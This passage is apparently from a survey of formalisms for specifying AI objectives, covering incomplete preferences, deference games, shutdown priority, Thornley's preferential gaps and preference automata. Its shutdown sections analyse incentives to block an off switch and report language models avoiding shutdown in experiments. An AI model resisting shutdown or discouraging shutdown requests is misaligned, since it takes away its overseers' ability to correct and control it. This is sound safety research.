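Asking works well if the resident has a preference she hasn't mentioned. If there is a real gap in her preferences, "Which plan is better for you?" has no true answer, but she can still make the decision by answering "Which plan shall I arrange?" Asking fails if she is too ill to answer when the decision is due. Asking also causes trouble if she picks S+ and the assistant records this as a lasting preference for safety, because she might just as easily have picked I+.

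Keeping the current plan stops the simple money pump, but it lets whoever set up the first plan decide. A resident who comes home from hospital under S+ stays under it, while another with the same preferences stays under I+ because she started there. If a resident has no plan yet, keeping things as they are means no care, which is presumably worse than either plan.

Choosing by a fair coin toss favours neither safety nor independence, but the resident still ends up with a score of 3 on one of them. A new toss at each offer also makes the money pump possible again. If the assistant holds I+ and accepts each unranked swap with probability ½, an offer of S followed by an offer of I leaves the resident with I a quarter of the time.

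A secondary rule can lead to cyclic choices. Suppose the assistant takes the cheaper of any two unranked plans. I+ is better than I on independence, S is unranked against both, and I costs less than S, which costs less than I+. The assistant then picks S over I+ and I over S on price, but I+ over I on independence. Discarding dominated plans before comparing prices prevents this cycle. But if the assistant looks after a thousand residents like this one, they all get the cheaper plan, so the assistant has in effect used price to decide between independence and safety.

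Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, lists similar responses, adds searching for a clearly better option, and concedes that none of them is ideal. A search would help here if it found plan T (7,7), which beats both I+ and S+ at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

### The case for partial objectives

A designer could avoid these difficulties by giving the assistant a complete ranking. Eckersley argues against this for high-stakes systems, using impossibility theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. In one such theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, four plausible principles together produce a circle. With made-up welfare scores, it runs through these populations:

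1. A few people all have a welfare of 90.
2. The same people have 91, and a great many others have 1. Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse, so this is at least as good as the first population.
3. As many people as in the second population all have 2. If enough people gain, equality makes up for the loss at the top, so this is at least as good as the second.
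4. The same number of people all have 3. Everyone is better off, so this is better than the third.

The fourth principle is that some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If the first population is one of these high-welfare populations, it is at least as good as the fourth population, which is therefore better than itself.

Eckersley would keep all four principles and make the objective uncertain. One way to do this is to leave some pairs of populations unranked. He proves that at least two of the required comparisons must then be left unranked. If only the first and fourth populations were unranked, the other three comparisons would imply, by transitivity, that the fourth is better than the first.

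The other way is to spread probability over complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one principle, so the probabilities of breaking each principle add up to at least 1. With n principles in the circle, there is therefore at least one principle that the agent has a probability of 1/n or more of breaking, or at least 25% here.

An agent that assigns each action a probability of being best can choose at random among the actions whose probability is high enough. Alternatively, it can take the most probable one if its lead exceeds some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Eckersley accepts that such rules will sometimes violate a principle, but argues that random violations don't systematically favour one objective. This argument is reasonable for a hospital that makes thousands of similar decisions, but much weaker for a single irreversible choice or for a patient harmed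 by the random choice.

One can also respond to the theorems by giving up a principle, as some philosophers do. Eckersley calls it irresponsible to build that choice into a system while people disagree about it. But his theorems are about populations. Choosing a care plan for one resident creates no such circle, so the case for leaving her plans unranked still depends on her own preferences.

He conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. One reason to doubt this is that an assistant that never ranks independence against safety can still prefer to control the resident's bank account if money helps with both. Controlling the account then scores higher under every utility function in its set, so leaving the two values unranked doesn't restrain it.

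### When a hard choice looks like a mistake

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, examine what happens when the assistant asks and the person has to pick. They use a *signalling game*, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other acts on it:

1. The person has a utility function that only she knows.
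2. She sends the assistant a set of choices she has made between options.
3. The assistant estimates her utility function from those choices.
4. It then puts a new option into effect, keeps the current one, or defers to her. If it defers, she either accepts the new option or switches the assistant off and keeps the current one.

The assistant's payoff is the person's utility, so it defers to her only if that serves her. Suppose it is sure that the current plan is worth 5 to her and a new one is worth 6. Switching to the new plan without asking her yields 6. Deferring also yields 6 if she never makes mistakes, but if she picks the wrong plan 10% of the time, it yields 5.9, so the assistant acts without her.

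Deferring can be better when the assistant is uncertain how good the new plan is. If the plan is equally likely to be worth 9 or 3, acting alone yields 6 on average. Deferring yields 6.7 with the same error rate, because she usually rejects the plan when it is bad. With an error rate of 40%, deferring yields only 5.8, so the assistant again does better acting alone.

Benavoli and colleagues prove in general that deferring to a person is never worse than acting alone if she is rational. If she makes mistakes, an assistant may defer when it is uncertain of her utility, but never when it is certain. In their simulations of 1,000 games with 30 noisy preferences each, an assistant that kept only a single best estimate of her utility never deferred.

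They then suppose that the person is rational but has two utility functions. When she has to choose between options that she can't compare, she weighs the two values, and the weight varies a little from one occasion to the next. If option x beats y by Δ₁ on the first value and Δ₂ on the second, the probability that she picks x is approximately

Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1−t)Δ₂) / (τ·|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where t is her average weight on the first value, τ is the standard deviation of that weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the care plans give these results:

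| Choice | How often she picks the first |
|---|---|
| I or S | 50% |
| I+ or S | 82% |
| I+ or I | almost always |

An assistant that assumes a single utility function will conclude that she values I+ at 6 and S at 5.5, and that she picks the wrong one 18% of the time. If it is sure of this, it expects 6 from arranging I+ itself and about 5.91 from deferring to her, so it doesn't consult her. But she made no mistakes, because she can't compare the two options and the question didn't let her say so.

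#### Preference data without a "cannot compare" answer

Developers usually collect preference data for language models by showing people two answers and requiring them to choose one. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that this procedure is "flawed from the start", because it makes forced choices between incomparable answers look like errors. They don't measure how often annotators meet pairs they can't compare, so the size of the problem is unknown.

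An extra button helps only if the software interprets it correctly. Eckersley notes that systems accepting "don't know" or "no preference" usually treat the answer as missing information or a near-tie. Neither interpretation fits someone who is torn between two values.

Forced choices do give some evidence of incomparability. The step from I to I+ adds half a point at equal weights. She almost always chooses I+ over I, but chooses it over S only 82% of the time. Someone who had trouble noticing half a point would be equally unreliable in both cases. A model with one fixed level of noise can't capture this difference, but a model with several utilities could. Benavoli and colleagues show that software can recover two hidden utility functions from 100 choices if the person may keep more than one option.

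#### What allowing gaps restores

If the person can say that options are incomparable, the assistant compares its actions by dominance. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, whether or not the assistant is certain, and they regard this as recovering the earlier result.

It is a weaker guarantee, however, because other actions may be undominated too. Suppose the resident has I+ and the assistant considers S+. If it defers, she keeps I+ because S+ isn't better, and the result is (9,3). If it imposes S+ without asking, the result is (3,9). Neither result dominates the other, so deferring to her and overruling her are also incomparable. The paper assumes that the assistant takes no action in such cases, but this is an additional rule that doesn't follow from dominance.

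### Giving shutdown strict priority

The same paper applies the game to shutdown. Each option now specifies whether the assistant shuts down and how it does its task. The assistant should never block a shutdown the person wants or cause one she doesn't want. Her preferences about shutdown should be independent of her preferences about the task.

Under these conditions, utility is the sum of a shutdown score and a task score. The assistant can provably meet both requirements only if the shutdown score depends on what the person has asked for. In the simplest version, the assistant gets a bonus for obeying that is larger than anything it could gain on the task by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 10, a bonus of 50 is too small for six tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because adding a task score to infinity changes nothing, so the assistant could no longer tell good work from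 bad.

Their solution is a lexicographic order that puts obedience to the shutdown instruction first and uses task scores only to break ties. If the resident tells the assistant to switch off at three, it does so even if it has not yet kept a promise. If she gives no such instruction, it looks after her as well as it can.

Giving obedience strict priority causes trouble when obedience is uncertain. An assistant that put the probability of obeying first might spend the whole day checking its off switch, because any reduction in the risk of failure would outrank caring for the person it assists. Benavoli and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with "do not kill", which could prohibit driving. They argue that shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare a safe state.

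The model also treats the instruction as outside the assistant's control. If the assistant can influence whether the resident gives it, obedience may score the same whether or not she does, and the task scores would then favour keeping her from asking.

### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley's proposal addresses that incentive by giving the agent a preferential gap between being shut down and continuing. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the proposal starts from a theorem about agents that care about what follows from pressing a shutdown button but not about whether they have tampered with the button. Under some further assumptions about rational choice, such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button is unpressed, and will cause the button to be pressed if it prefers what happens then.

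An agent avoids both only if it has neither preference. Thornley therefore wants agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). The care assistant would prefer a good morning to a bad morning and a good full day to a bad full day, but it would have no preference between any morning and any full day.

Indifference could still give the assistant a reason to keep running. If it were indifferent between stopping at noon with a score of 3 and stopping at five with a score of 6, it would prefer stopping at five with a score of 7 to stopping at noon with 3. With a preferential gap between the original two options, no such improvement would create a preference.

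POST only covers trajectories, so the agent also needs a rule for gambles. Suppose it compares actions separately for each length, and blocking the off switch uses up a little time:

| | Stops at noon | Stops at five | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 50%, score 3 | 50%, score 6 | 4.5 |
| Blocks the switch | 10%, score 2 | 90%, score 5 | 4.7 |

An agent that maximises the average blocks the switch. An agent that compares options separately at each length leaves the switch alone, because blocking it lowers the score in both columns. Thorstad likens this to refusing to pay tax because, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. This reasoning ignores how the action affects the probabilities, which is a mistake when deciding whether to pay tax but is what the agent is designed to do here.

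#### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues began testing the idea in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), and Cullen, Garland and colleagues continued the work in 2026. In the later design, as Thorstad describes it, an agent collects coins on a small grid, and the game ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent reaches a button that extends it. The reward function, DReST, reduces the agent's reward for repeating a game length, so an agent that varies the length does better than one that always picks the longest.

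Cullen and colleagues score a policy π on two measures, where L is the length of the game and C the number of coins:

Neutrality(π) = −Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness(π) = Σ Pr(L = l) · (average C at length l) / (best possible average C at length l)

Neutrality is highest when all lengths are equally likely. Usefulness is highest when the agent does as well as possible within whichever length it gets. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

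These scores can stay the same even when an agent gives up a lot. Suppose the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the most it can collect is one coin in the short game and two in the long one. If it plays optimally, an agent that always presses the button collects two coins, and one that presses it half the time averages 1.5. Both have a Usefulness of 1. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax", and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Usefulness differs from ordinary usefulness.

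If a care assistant were equally ready to stop at noon or at five, people couldn't rely on it to make a call at four. It might partly compensate by calling the daughter at nine, since that is the best choice whether it stops at noon or at five.

Random choice is also a safety problem in itself. In the grid, a perfectly Neutral agent extends its own running time in half of all games. If blocking the off switch left the care assistant no worse off, it would have no reason either to block it or to refrain, and might block it by chance. The argument from the table works only if resistance makes the agent worse off at every length.

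The gap may also close under further training. If a developer later rewards the agent for its total number of coins, longer games earn more reward, so reinforcement makes the agent more likely to choose them. Fine-tuning on forced comparisons also tends to close the gap, because the resulting reward model gives every answer a single number. The grid results don't show how much of this training the gap would survive, because DReST keeps rewarding the agent for varying the length of its games.

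#### Whether the gap is needed

Thorstad argues that the problem may be smaller than Thornley's theorem suggests. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, either because it respects the request or because it takes the request as evidence of danger. Such a system resembles Benavoli and colleagues' uncertain assistant and fails in the same circumstances, when it is confident and wrong or doesn't care what people want. The main advantage of Thornley's gap is that it doesn't depend on the system having good values.

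Evidence on whether current models resist shutdown is mixed. Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 language models that requesting the next maths problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Some of the resistance was therefore probably confusion about the instructions, and a gap in preferences would be a disproportionate remedy for that.

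### Preferences that hold only within a context

Thornley's idea can apply to differences other than length. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building tool-like AI systems with *locally coherent* preferences, which no single utility function can represent. Such a system ranks every pair of outcomes within one context, such as a particular task for a particular person, but leaves some pairs from different contexts unranked.

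Such gaps would remove the assistant's incentive to influence how often the resident asks for a promise, an incentive that both the promise formula and the reward machine can create. If days with a request and days without one are separate contexts, the assistant has no reason to prevent or encourage requests and only tries to do well on whichever kind of day it gets.

The assistant may still change the context by accident or at random, just as a neutral agent may extend its running time. The designer also has to decide where one context ends and the next begins. If the period after a fall counts as a new context, the assistant will look after the resident well once she has fallen, but it will have no preference between a day when she falls and a day when she doesn't.

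## How the formalisms compare and combine

A formalism for the care assistant should let it remember its promise and leave plans I+ (9,3) and S+ (3,9) unranked. Temporal logic and reward machines provide memory, and vector utilities allow unranked plans, but few formalisms do both.

### Seventeen formalisms compared

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms for specifying an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they work out whether the first formalism can express everything the second can.

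In this comparison, an objective is a ranking of all the policies in an environment. Formalism X can express formalism Y if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, X can produce every ranking of policies that Y can produce. If X misses even one of those rankings in one environment, it can't express Y. But the designer may write a new specification for each environment, so the test doesn't show whether a formula written for one home would work in another.

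None of the practical formalisms comes out on top. Each of these five can express a ranking that the other four can't:

- linear temporal logic (LTL), which ranks policies by the probability of satisfying a formula;
- reward machines;
- *limit-average rewards*, which rank policies by their average reward per step over an endless run;
- *outer nonlinear rewards*, which apply a function to the expected return;
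- *regularised rewards*, which subtract a penalty that depends on how the policy spreads its probabilities over actions.

Reward machines fall short because a tiny change in a policy changes its score only slightly, whereas LTL scores can jump. Suppose the assistant serves forever and must never lock the resident in. A policy that locks her in with probability one in a million at each step will almost certainly do so eventually, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0, while a policy that never locks her in satisfies it with probability 1. Under a reward machine with discount factor γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for the first violation, the risky policy scores only about 0.0001 lower than the safe one. No reward machine can give all the risky policies the same score, however small the risk, and still rank the safe one above them.

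This doesn't affect the promise to ring the daughter. The day has a fixed last step, so discounting multiplies every policy's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

In a deterministic environment, a single LTL formula can't strictly rank three deterministic policies, because each policy produces one trajectory and the formula is either true or false of it. For example, a designer might prefer that an assistant call at noon rather than at four, and at four rather than never. One LTL formula can't express this ranking, but an ordinary Markov reward can.

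Events that happen only at the start don't affect a limit-average reward. If two assistants behave identically except that one breaks a promise on the first day, their averages are equal.

Outer nonlinear rewards can express a probability threshold. Suppose the designer is satisfied with any policy that keeps the promise at least 95% of the time and doesn't care about further improvement. She can give a reward of 1 for a kept promise, then apply a function that returns 1 if the expected reward is at least 0.95 and 0 otherwise. The function has to come after the expectation. If the day can go only two ways, with utilities u(kept) and u(broken), a policy that keeps the promise with probability q scores

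q·u(kept) + (1−q)·u(broken).

If q = 0.96 and q = 0.99 tie, the two utilities must be equal, so q = 0.5 ties with them too.

### Expressive on paper

Some of the formalisms are equivalent in what they can express, but this is less useful than it sounds. Subramani and colleagues prove that a function applied to the return of one Markov reward can express any objective that a utility function over trajectories can. Their proof chooses the rewards and the discount factor so that no two trajectories have the same return. For example, if there are nine possible transitions, a designer can give them rewards from 0 to 8 and set γ = 0.1. The digits of the return then list every transition in order, so the function can assign each trajectory its own value. This leaves all the difficulty in specifying the function, which need not be continuous or follow any pattern.

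A function of several expected returns can express any function of the probabilities that a policy gives to trajectories. But it may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. With 100 states and 10 actions, that is 100,000 rewards.

Subramani and colleagues don't assess how hard the formalisms are to optimise, but they suspect that those at the top of their ordering are intractable in general. They advise designers to choose a formalism that suits the task. They consider only policies that depend solely on the current state, but report that many, though not all, of their results carry over to policies with memory.

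For the care plans, a more serious limit is that all 17 formalisms, including those with several rewards, rank every pair of policies. The study therefore can't show which formalisms better represent a preferential gap.

### More dimensions don't replace memory

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) considers a vector of Markov rewards where the designer sets a minimum expected return for each reward and accepts every policy that meets all the minimums. This can express the "exclusive or" task, in which the agent must take a different action in each of two states. One reward gives 1 each time the agent takes action 2, and the other gives −1. Ignoring discounting, a deterministic policy meets minimums of 0.5 and −1.5, respectively, if and only if it takes action 2 exactly once.

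Miura gives a general condition for when a vector of rewards, each with a minimum, can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. The condition uses each policy's record of how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A separating vector exists if and only if no unacceptable policy's record is a weighted average of acceptable policies' records. The vector needs at most as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. A single reward with a minimum is enough if and only if no weighted average of acceptable records equals a weighted average of unacceptable ones.

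A deterministic policy's record is never a weighted average of different records. A vector can therefore separate any two lists of deterministic policies, as long as no policy on one list behaves identically to a policy on the other.

Policies that choose at random are harder to exclude. Suppose the assistant's state doesn't record promises, and each day it tosses one coin to decide whether to promise and another to decide whether to ring. It breaks a promise on a quarter of days. Its rates of promising and ringing are exactly halfway between those of an assistant that always does both and one that never does either. By Miura's condition, no number of Markov rewards can exclude the coin-tossing assistant while accepting the other two, so the designer still needs an automaton or an extra bit in the state to track promises.

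### Partial orders over temporal goals

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, combine temporal formulas with incomplete preferences. Their construction has six steps:

1. The designer writes each outcome she cares about as an LTL formula over finite traces and says which outcomes are better than which. She may leave pairs unranked. Every trace has to satisfy at least one formula, so she may need to add one for "none of these".
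2. If a trace satisfies several formulas, the software keeps only the best, meaning those to which it satisfies no preferred alternative. Trace A is at least as good as trace B if every formula kept for A is at least as good as some formula kept for B.
3. The software turns each formula into an automaton, runs the automata in parallel and groups the combined states that rank equally. The result is a *preference automaton*, which has a partial order over these groups where an ordinary automaton has accepting states.
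4. It pairs the preference automaton with the environment to form a product, as for a single formula. Every run ends in one of the groups.
5. For each group, it creates an objective: the probability of ending in that group or a better one.
6. It looks for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy dominates on these objectives.

They prove that no policy is better than such a policy under the designer's partial order. The proof assumes that every run eventually ends, and the method requires the environment's transition probabilities.

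#### The promise and the care plans

Let Φ be the promise formula, G(p → (¬d U c)), and let *i⁺*, *i*, *s⁺* and *s* be true when plan I+, I, S+ or S is in place. Suppose the assistant arranges exactly one plan each morning. The designer can then write five outcomes:

| Outcome | Formula | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Promise kept, plan I+ | Φ ∧ F i⁺ | probability of this outcome |
| Promise kept, plan I | Φ ∧ F i | probability of this outcome or the one with I+ |
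| Promise kept, plan S+ | Φ ∧ F s⁺ | probability of this outcome |
| Promise kept, plan S | Φ ∧ F s | probability of this outcome or the one with S+ |
| Promise broken | ¬Φ | none, since every outcome is at least this good |

She ranks I+ above I, S+ above S, and all four above a broken promise. A policy that always keeps its promise scores (1,1,0,0) on the four objectives if it arranges I+, (0,1,0,0) if it arranges I, (0,0,1,1) if it arranges S+, and (0,0,0,1) if it arranges S. I+ therefore dominates I, S+ dominates S, and neither independence plan is ranked against either safety plan. The preference automaton tracks whether a promise is outstanding, so the construction represents both the promise and the gap in her ranking.

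But the partial order doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose the assistant can keep its promise only half the time under I+, because it is often away from the phone, but can always keep it under S+. The two policies score (0.5,0.5,0,0) and (0,0,1,1), so neither dominates the other. Because I+ and S+ are unranked, the method may select the policy under which the assistant breaks half its promises.

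Rahmani and colleagues offer two other ways to derive objectives from the partial order, and both would add the overall probability of keeping the promise as an objective. Neither would rank the reliable policy higher, because the risky one still has a higher probability of a kept promise under an independence plan. A set of utility functions could rank the reliable policy higher. If the weight on independence ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, subtracting three points for a broken promise makes the S+ policy better at every weight.

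#### The garden experiment

Rahmani and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot bee that pollinates a garden. Its owner, Bob, most wants it to pollinate tulips and then another kind of flower. His next choices, which he doesn't rank against each other, are that it pollinates only tulips or that it pollinates two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids. Any other result is worse than all of these. The bee has enough charge for 12 steps, can't work in the rain and has to hide when a bird comes near.

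The environment had 10,460 states, and its product with the preference automaton had 36,649. When the bee's movements sometimes went wrong, the product had about 2.6 million transitions. Building the environment and the product took about five seconds.

Computing every Pareto-optimal policy is generally infeasible, so they drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each way of deriving objectives and found the best policy for each set. None of these policies dominated another, as the theorem implies. The probability of Bob's favourite outcome never exceeded about 24%, even with most of the weight on it, because reaching it takes all 12 steps.

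The results also show that the reliability of the bee's movements can affect which of the unranked outcomes it pursues. With equal weights and reliable movements, the bee pollinated only tulips with probability 0.70 and two kinds starting with another flower with probability 0.05. With the same preferences and weights, but with each movement going as intended only 70% of the time, these probabilities became 0.12 and 0.82. The bee switched because unreliable movements greatly reduced its chance of achieving "tulips only", and therefore also its chance of Bob's favourite outcome.

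Two later papers use preference automata when several agents act in the same environment: *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) and *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025). The automaton tracks events, and a separate order ranks its states. The resident and her daughter could therefore share one automaton and rank its states differently.

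#### Learning the order from comparisons

Rahmani and Fu infer a preference automaton from pairs of traces. For each pair, a person can say that one trace is better, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable.

It matters that the software records "can't compare" separately from "equally good". Suppose the resident prefers a day under I+ to a day under I and can't compare either with a day under S. If the software records both comparisons with S as "equally good", then I+ and I must be equally good too, which contradicts her preference for I+. This is the small-improvement argument, and it means that no preference automaton fits the recorded answers.

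The software has to learn the temporal goals as well as their order. Rahmani and Fu's algorithm first infers a partial order from the answers, then builds a tree of all the traces and merges states where this is consistent with the answers. If the sample contains enough of the right comparisons, the algorithm provably finds the smallest automaton that represents the person's preferences. The proof also assumes that every answer is correct, which is optimistic because people often reverse their choices in experiments.

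### Values in order of priority

A designer may find it easier to sort values by importance than to rank whole outcomes. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, write each value as a finite-trace LTL formula and assign it to a priority level. They propose two ways to compare plans, both of which start at the highest level:

- *By inclusion*: a plan is better if it satisfies every value at that level that the other plan satisfies, and at least one more.
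- *By counting*: a plan is better if it satisfies more values at that level.

Suppose the top level contains "keep promises" and "never leave the resident alone while she is unwell", and the next level contains "leave the keys in the hall". If the resident falls ill away from the phone shortly before the deadline, the assistant can stay with her or ring the daughter but not both, and either is better than neither.

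Under inclusion, staying and ringing are incomparable because each satisfies a value that the other violates. Inclusion uses lower levels only when the plans satisfy exactly the same values above, so those levels don't affect the comparison here. Under counting, each plan satisfies one value at the top level, so they tie there and the keys break the tie. Counting also depends on how the designer divides up her values. If she splits promise-keeping into a rule about calls and a rule about visits, a plan can earn two points for what used to earn one.

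Grandi and colleagues also let the designer choose where the agent's own goals rank among its values, and they call this position the agent's *degree of morality*. They suggest restricting the choice so that a robot's goals can't override its safety values. Their framework covers a single agent in a known environment where actions have deterministic results, so it gives no way to weigh a small risk to a high-priority value.

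### Temporal preferences as several reward machines

Reward machines can also supply the components of a vector reward. In *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries* (Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, 2026), a user writes finite-trace LTL formulas for what she would like an agent to do differently from its existing policy, and the software turns each formula into a reward machine. Another machine gives the agent 1 for each action that matches the existing policy and −5 for each that doesn't. A version of Q-learning then looks for the Pareto-optimal policies, and the user chooses among them.

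The method accepts only two kinds of formula. A *co-safety* formula, such as "eventually collect the treasure", becomes permanently true at some point in any trace that satisfies it, and the machine then gives a reward of 1. A *safety* formula, such as "always stay away from cliffs", becomes permanently false at some point in any trace that violates it, and the machine then gives −1.

The promise formula is neither. If the resident switches the assistant off at noon with a promise outstanding, the trace violates the formula, but a longer trace could still have satisfied it. Replacing "until" with "weak until" gives G(p → (¬d W c)), which is a safety formula. The only change in meaning is that a promise no longer counts as broken if the day ends before its deadline.

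Its reward machine then subtracts 1 for a broken promise. With that penalty alone, never promising would be a good strategy. The machine for the old policy partly prevents this. Suppose the old policy promises at nine but never rings. The assistant can fix this with one change, either ringing at four or not promising at nine. Discounting gives the later change a smaller penalty, so the assistant rings. Without discounting, the two penalties would be equal.

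Lequen and colleagues tested the method on grids of 54 to 130 states and on a simulated restaurant with 576 states. Each run took at most two minutes. In one grid, the user wanted the agent to collect a treasure and stay away from cliffs, and the software returned four policies: the old one, one for each wish and one for both. When the treasure lay beside a cliff, the software correctly returned only three.

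They report faster learning than with ordinary Q-learning, but their agent had the old policy to guide it, while the Q-learning agent started from scratch. The environments were also deterministic. A larger problem for the care assistant is that the method relies on a person to choose among the alternatives it produces. It keeps I+ and S+ separate until the resident picks one, and it can't act for her if she doesn't.

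### The formalisms side by side

The percentages in this table come from different tasks, so they don't show which formalism is easiest to write.

| Formalism | Depends on history | Leaves options unranked | Degrees of value | Optimisation guarantees | Ease of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | only what the state records | no | yes | table-based Q-learning converges to an optimal policy | 53% of experts in one test wrote rewards that missed the task |
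| Utility over trajectories | yes, without limit | no | yes | none in general; some are too hard even to evaluate | needs one number per trajectory unless it has a compact form |
| Linear temporal logic | yes, if a finite automaton can track it | no | no | good for traces of fixed length; without an end, only finitary formulas are learnable | researchers got 28% of formulas wrong on difficult questions |
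| Signal temporal logic | yes, with time limits | no | yes, as margins | learnable if every time interval has an upper limit | people checking specifications were right 45% of the time |
| Reward machine | yes, if a finite automaton can track it | no | yes | table-based learning converges to an optimal policy in the product | a language model wrote 114 of 120 correctly from simple instructions |
| Vector reward with a weighted sum | only what the state records | no | yes | as for a Markov reward | people often can't predict what their weights will do |
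| Vector reward with Pareto dominance | only what the state records | yes | yes, for each value | undominated policies exist, but there may be very many | needs no exchange rates |
| Set of utility functions | yes, if defined over trajectories | yes | yes | maximising one that respects all strict preferences avoids dominated choices | a range of weights may be enough |
| Interval-valued utility | only if defined over trajectories | yes, but it may lose or add rankings | yes, as a range | comparisons are quick but sometimes wrong | easier to state than exact numbers |
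| Conditional preference network | no | yes, but a gap looks the same as an unstated preference | no | the best outcome is easy to find without cycles; comparing two can be very hard | uses everyday conditional statements |
| Priority levels over temporal formulas | yes | by inclusion, but not by counting | no | defined for known environments without chance | needs formulas sorted by importance |
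| Partial order over temporal goals | yes | yes | no | finds an undominated policy if the environment is known and every run ends | needs formulas and an order among them |
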